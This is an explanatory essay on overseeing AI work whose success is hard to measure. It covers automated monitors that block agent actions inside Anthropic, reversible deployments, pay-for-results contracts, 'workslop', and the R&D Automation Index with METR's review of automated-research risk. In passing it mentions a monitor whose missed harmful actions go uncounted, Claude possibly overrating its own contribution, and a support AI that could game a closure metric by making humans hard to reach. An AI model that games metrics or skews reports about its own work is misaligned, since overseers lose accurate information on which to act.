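With enough agents, people end up supervising the automated monitors. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and passed about 50 to people. These figures measure the monitors' activity, but not how many harmful actions they missed.

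Approval is also a weaker safeguard when the approver can't tell good work from bad, as with the doctors in the US health programme. A managing director who signs off a well-written reorganisation plan may be no better than the AI at judging whether it will work. In that case the signature establishes who is to blame if the plan fails, which has some value, but it doesn't make the plan safer.

### Starting where mistakes are easy to undo

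Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited the damage a mistake could do. One agent investigates faults and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the systems it investigates. Other agents work in a test environment, and their changes must pass fixed checks before they reach a live system. Among the surveyed agents, 52% mainly serve the organisation's own employees. Interviewed teams said they often start with internal users because errors matter less and experts are close at hand.

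This approach needs less information than the others. In the earlier delegation example, the AI costs $5 and a person costs $400. If the company can be sure that a bad result will never cost more than $395, unchecked AI work is at least as cheap as doing the work by hand, however rarely the AI succeeds. The company needs a limit on the damage, which is often much easier to find than a success rate. (The limit has to include the value of the good analysis that the company didn't get.)

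Some of the most important management decisions can't be made reversible. The company could try the new team structure with six volunteers for a month and then return them to their old teams, but it couldn't bring back a senior employee who had resigned in the meantime. A small trial might also miss the plan's main effects, since six volunteers can't show what happens when the whole department changes at once.

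Experience with safe uses may also be weak evidence about risky ones. An agent that has written 500 useful fault reports has shown that it can find faults, but not that it can repair a live system. The company still has to decide when to remove the limits, and for that it needs evidence it didn't need while the limits were in place.

### Paying for results

A company could instead buy the work from a supplier and pay only if it succeeds. The supplier then bears the cost of failure, so it has a reason to check the work. Having the supplier check may be efficient because it knows its own system best. This arrangement resembles the liability rules that Catalini and colleagues recommend, except that the parties agree on the penalty in advance.

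However, the contract has to define success, so the company and the supplier have to negotiate the missing metric. A supplier might charge $1 for every support request its AI closes. If the AI solves 600 of 1,000 requests and closes another 100 because the customers give up, the company pays $700, or about $1.17 for each solved request. The supplier could earn more by making it harder to reach a human, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. If the company paid only for requests that customers don't reopen within a week, it would still pay for those from customers who had given up.

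Payment by results can work well when both sides can soon observe the result and agree on what would have happened without the agent. Many agents don't meet the second condition. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 26% of respondents said they had no meaningful baseline for their agent. For the reorganisation plan, the supplier would have to wait a year for its money and then argue about what had caused any improvement. It would probably charge a lot for that risk, or insist on a measure it could easily influence.

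### Letting work go out unchecked

Sending out work unchecked is sometimes the cheapest option, as in the delegation example where a check costs $350. A first draft that its author will rewrite anyway also hardly needs a formal check.

It's hard to tell how often organisations deploy AI without a success metric. Anthropic classified 45% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as automated, where the user hands over the task, and 52% as augmented, where the user and Claude work on it together. Businesses that build Claude into their own software hand over more. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten of their interactions were automated in the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's study. But the record of a conversation ends when Claude delivers its answer, so it doesn't show whether anyone checked the answer or even read it.

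The more recent data suggests that people also hand over tasks without a fixed answer. Anthropic (2026) found that building a website leaves much more to Claude's judgement than translating a document does, since the original text largely determines the translation. People who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks over the next year.

Expectations of this kind are easy to exaggerate. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes a survey of about 9,700 users, in which 33% thought AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90%, and about 4% said their entire job. So about half of users thought AI could handle at least 30% of their work, which is a weaker claim than the headline. People may also be unwilling to hand over a task even if they think AI could do it.

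When people pass on work without checking it, the recipient has to check it. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) use the word "workslop" for AI-generated memos, reports and code that look finished but lack substance. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. About 41% had received workslop in the previous month, and they said each incident took almost two hours to sort out, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside*. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that coworkers sent 40% of the workslop and staff sent another 18% to their managers.

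Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, collaborated on the research. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork* puts the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 people. These figures are consistent if the $186 applies only to the 41% of employees who received workslop. If it applied to every employee, the total would be about $22 million a year.

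Both numbers also depend on respondents' estimates of how much time they lost. Recipients may wrongly blame AI for a bad document, and Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that people were writing poor memos long before AI. The calculation doesn't subtract the time senders saved, so it can't show whether AI made these companies less productive overall. In a follow-up article, *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) blame management rather than the technology. They may be right, but a company that trains managers also benefits from that conclusion.

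The survey is still decent evidence that the problem is common, and the incentive behind it is simple. If an employee saves an hour by sending an unchecked report and a colleague spends two hours repairing it, the company loses an hour overall, but the employee's own productivity figures would show only the hour saved. A company could reduce the problem by making the sender responsible for checking, but some of AI's apparent time savings would then disappear.

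### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

An organisation may also have trouble measuring how much it has automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to show the public how much AI is contributing to building its own successors. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

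Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The word "leads" can easily obscure the fact that a person still supervises the work. Ghaffary makes this less obvious in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* by describing more than a quarter of the work as "driven by" Claude.

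Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. In July, researchers sampled 20% of the work each week and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Claude therefore helped to measure its own contribution and might overrate it, as some AI judges seem to favour models from their own developer. The records could mislead even a fair judge, because they may contain a researcher's two-line request and Claude's long reply but omit the afternoon the researcher spent working out what to ask.

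The result also depends on choices that have no obviously right answer. The line between close direction and supervision is blurry, and well over half of the work was at level 3. If a different rater moved one in ten of those tasks up a level, the 26% would become about 32%. How the tasks are weighted matters even more. If the 26 tasks in every 100 that Claude leads would take a person an hour each, and the other 74 would take five hours each, Claude leads only about 7% of the work measured in hours. And if one of those 74 tasks is deciding which model to train next, neither percentage reflects its importance.

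The increase since February, from under 1% to 26%, is probably more reliable than the 26% figure itself. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a consistent bias would affect both figures, and it is hard to see how it could turn a small change into such a large one. According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic says that other labs could reproduce the index with third-party validation. Validation would help with mistakes and exaggeration, but it wouldn't settle how to weight the tasks.

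METR has since tried to measure something closer to what people want to know, which is whether AI is speeding up the research. METR had access to extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that, according to METR's analysis, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A doubling of speed and a 26% share of tasks can both be correct, because they measure different things.

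Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR writes that even researchers at the two organisations, who could see this evidence, were very unsure about it, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Staff surveys wouldn't easily settle the question either, since METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed to the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from them.

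This uncertainty affects safety decisions. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR agreed with the company, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A threshold is supposed to replace case-by-case judgement with a rule, which works only if people can tell when they have reached it.

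### Legal limits on decisions about people's jobs

Dismissals and promotions are among the hardest decisions to score because the employer, the worker and the worker's colleagues may all want different things. Lawmakers have responded mainly by requiring a human role. A California law from September 2026 concerns firing decisions that AI makes alone. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to choose job applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor workers' performance. Employers will have to assign oversight of these systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

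The EU's duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for employment systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery.

Requiring a person to take part in the decision clearly helps when nobody can agree on a score, because a manager can listen to an explanation that isn't in the data and a worker has someone to argue with. But any rule against AI-only decisions leaves open how much the person has to contribute. A manager who approves 40 dismissals in ten minutes has spent an average of 15 seconds on each. An employer could record how often managers overrule the system, but a low rate might mean that the system is good or that nobody is really checking.

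A high rate of overruling wouldn't prove that the oversight is good either. In the study by Hoffman and colleagues, the more often managers overruled the job test, the sooner their hires left. If retention were all that mattered, the law would sometimes make decisions worse by insisting on human judgement. A worker facing dismissal may reasonably care more about getting a hearing, which retention figures don't measure.
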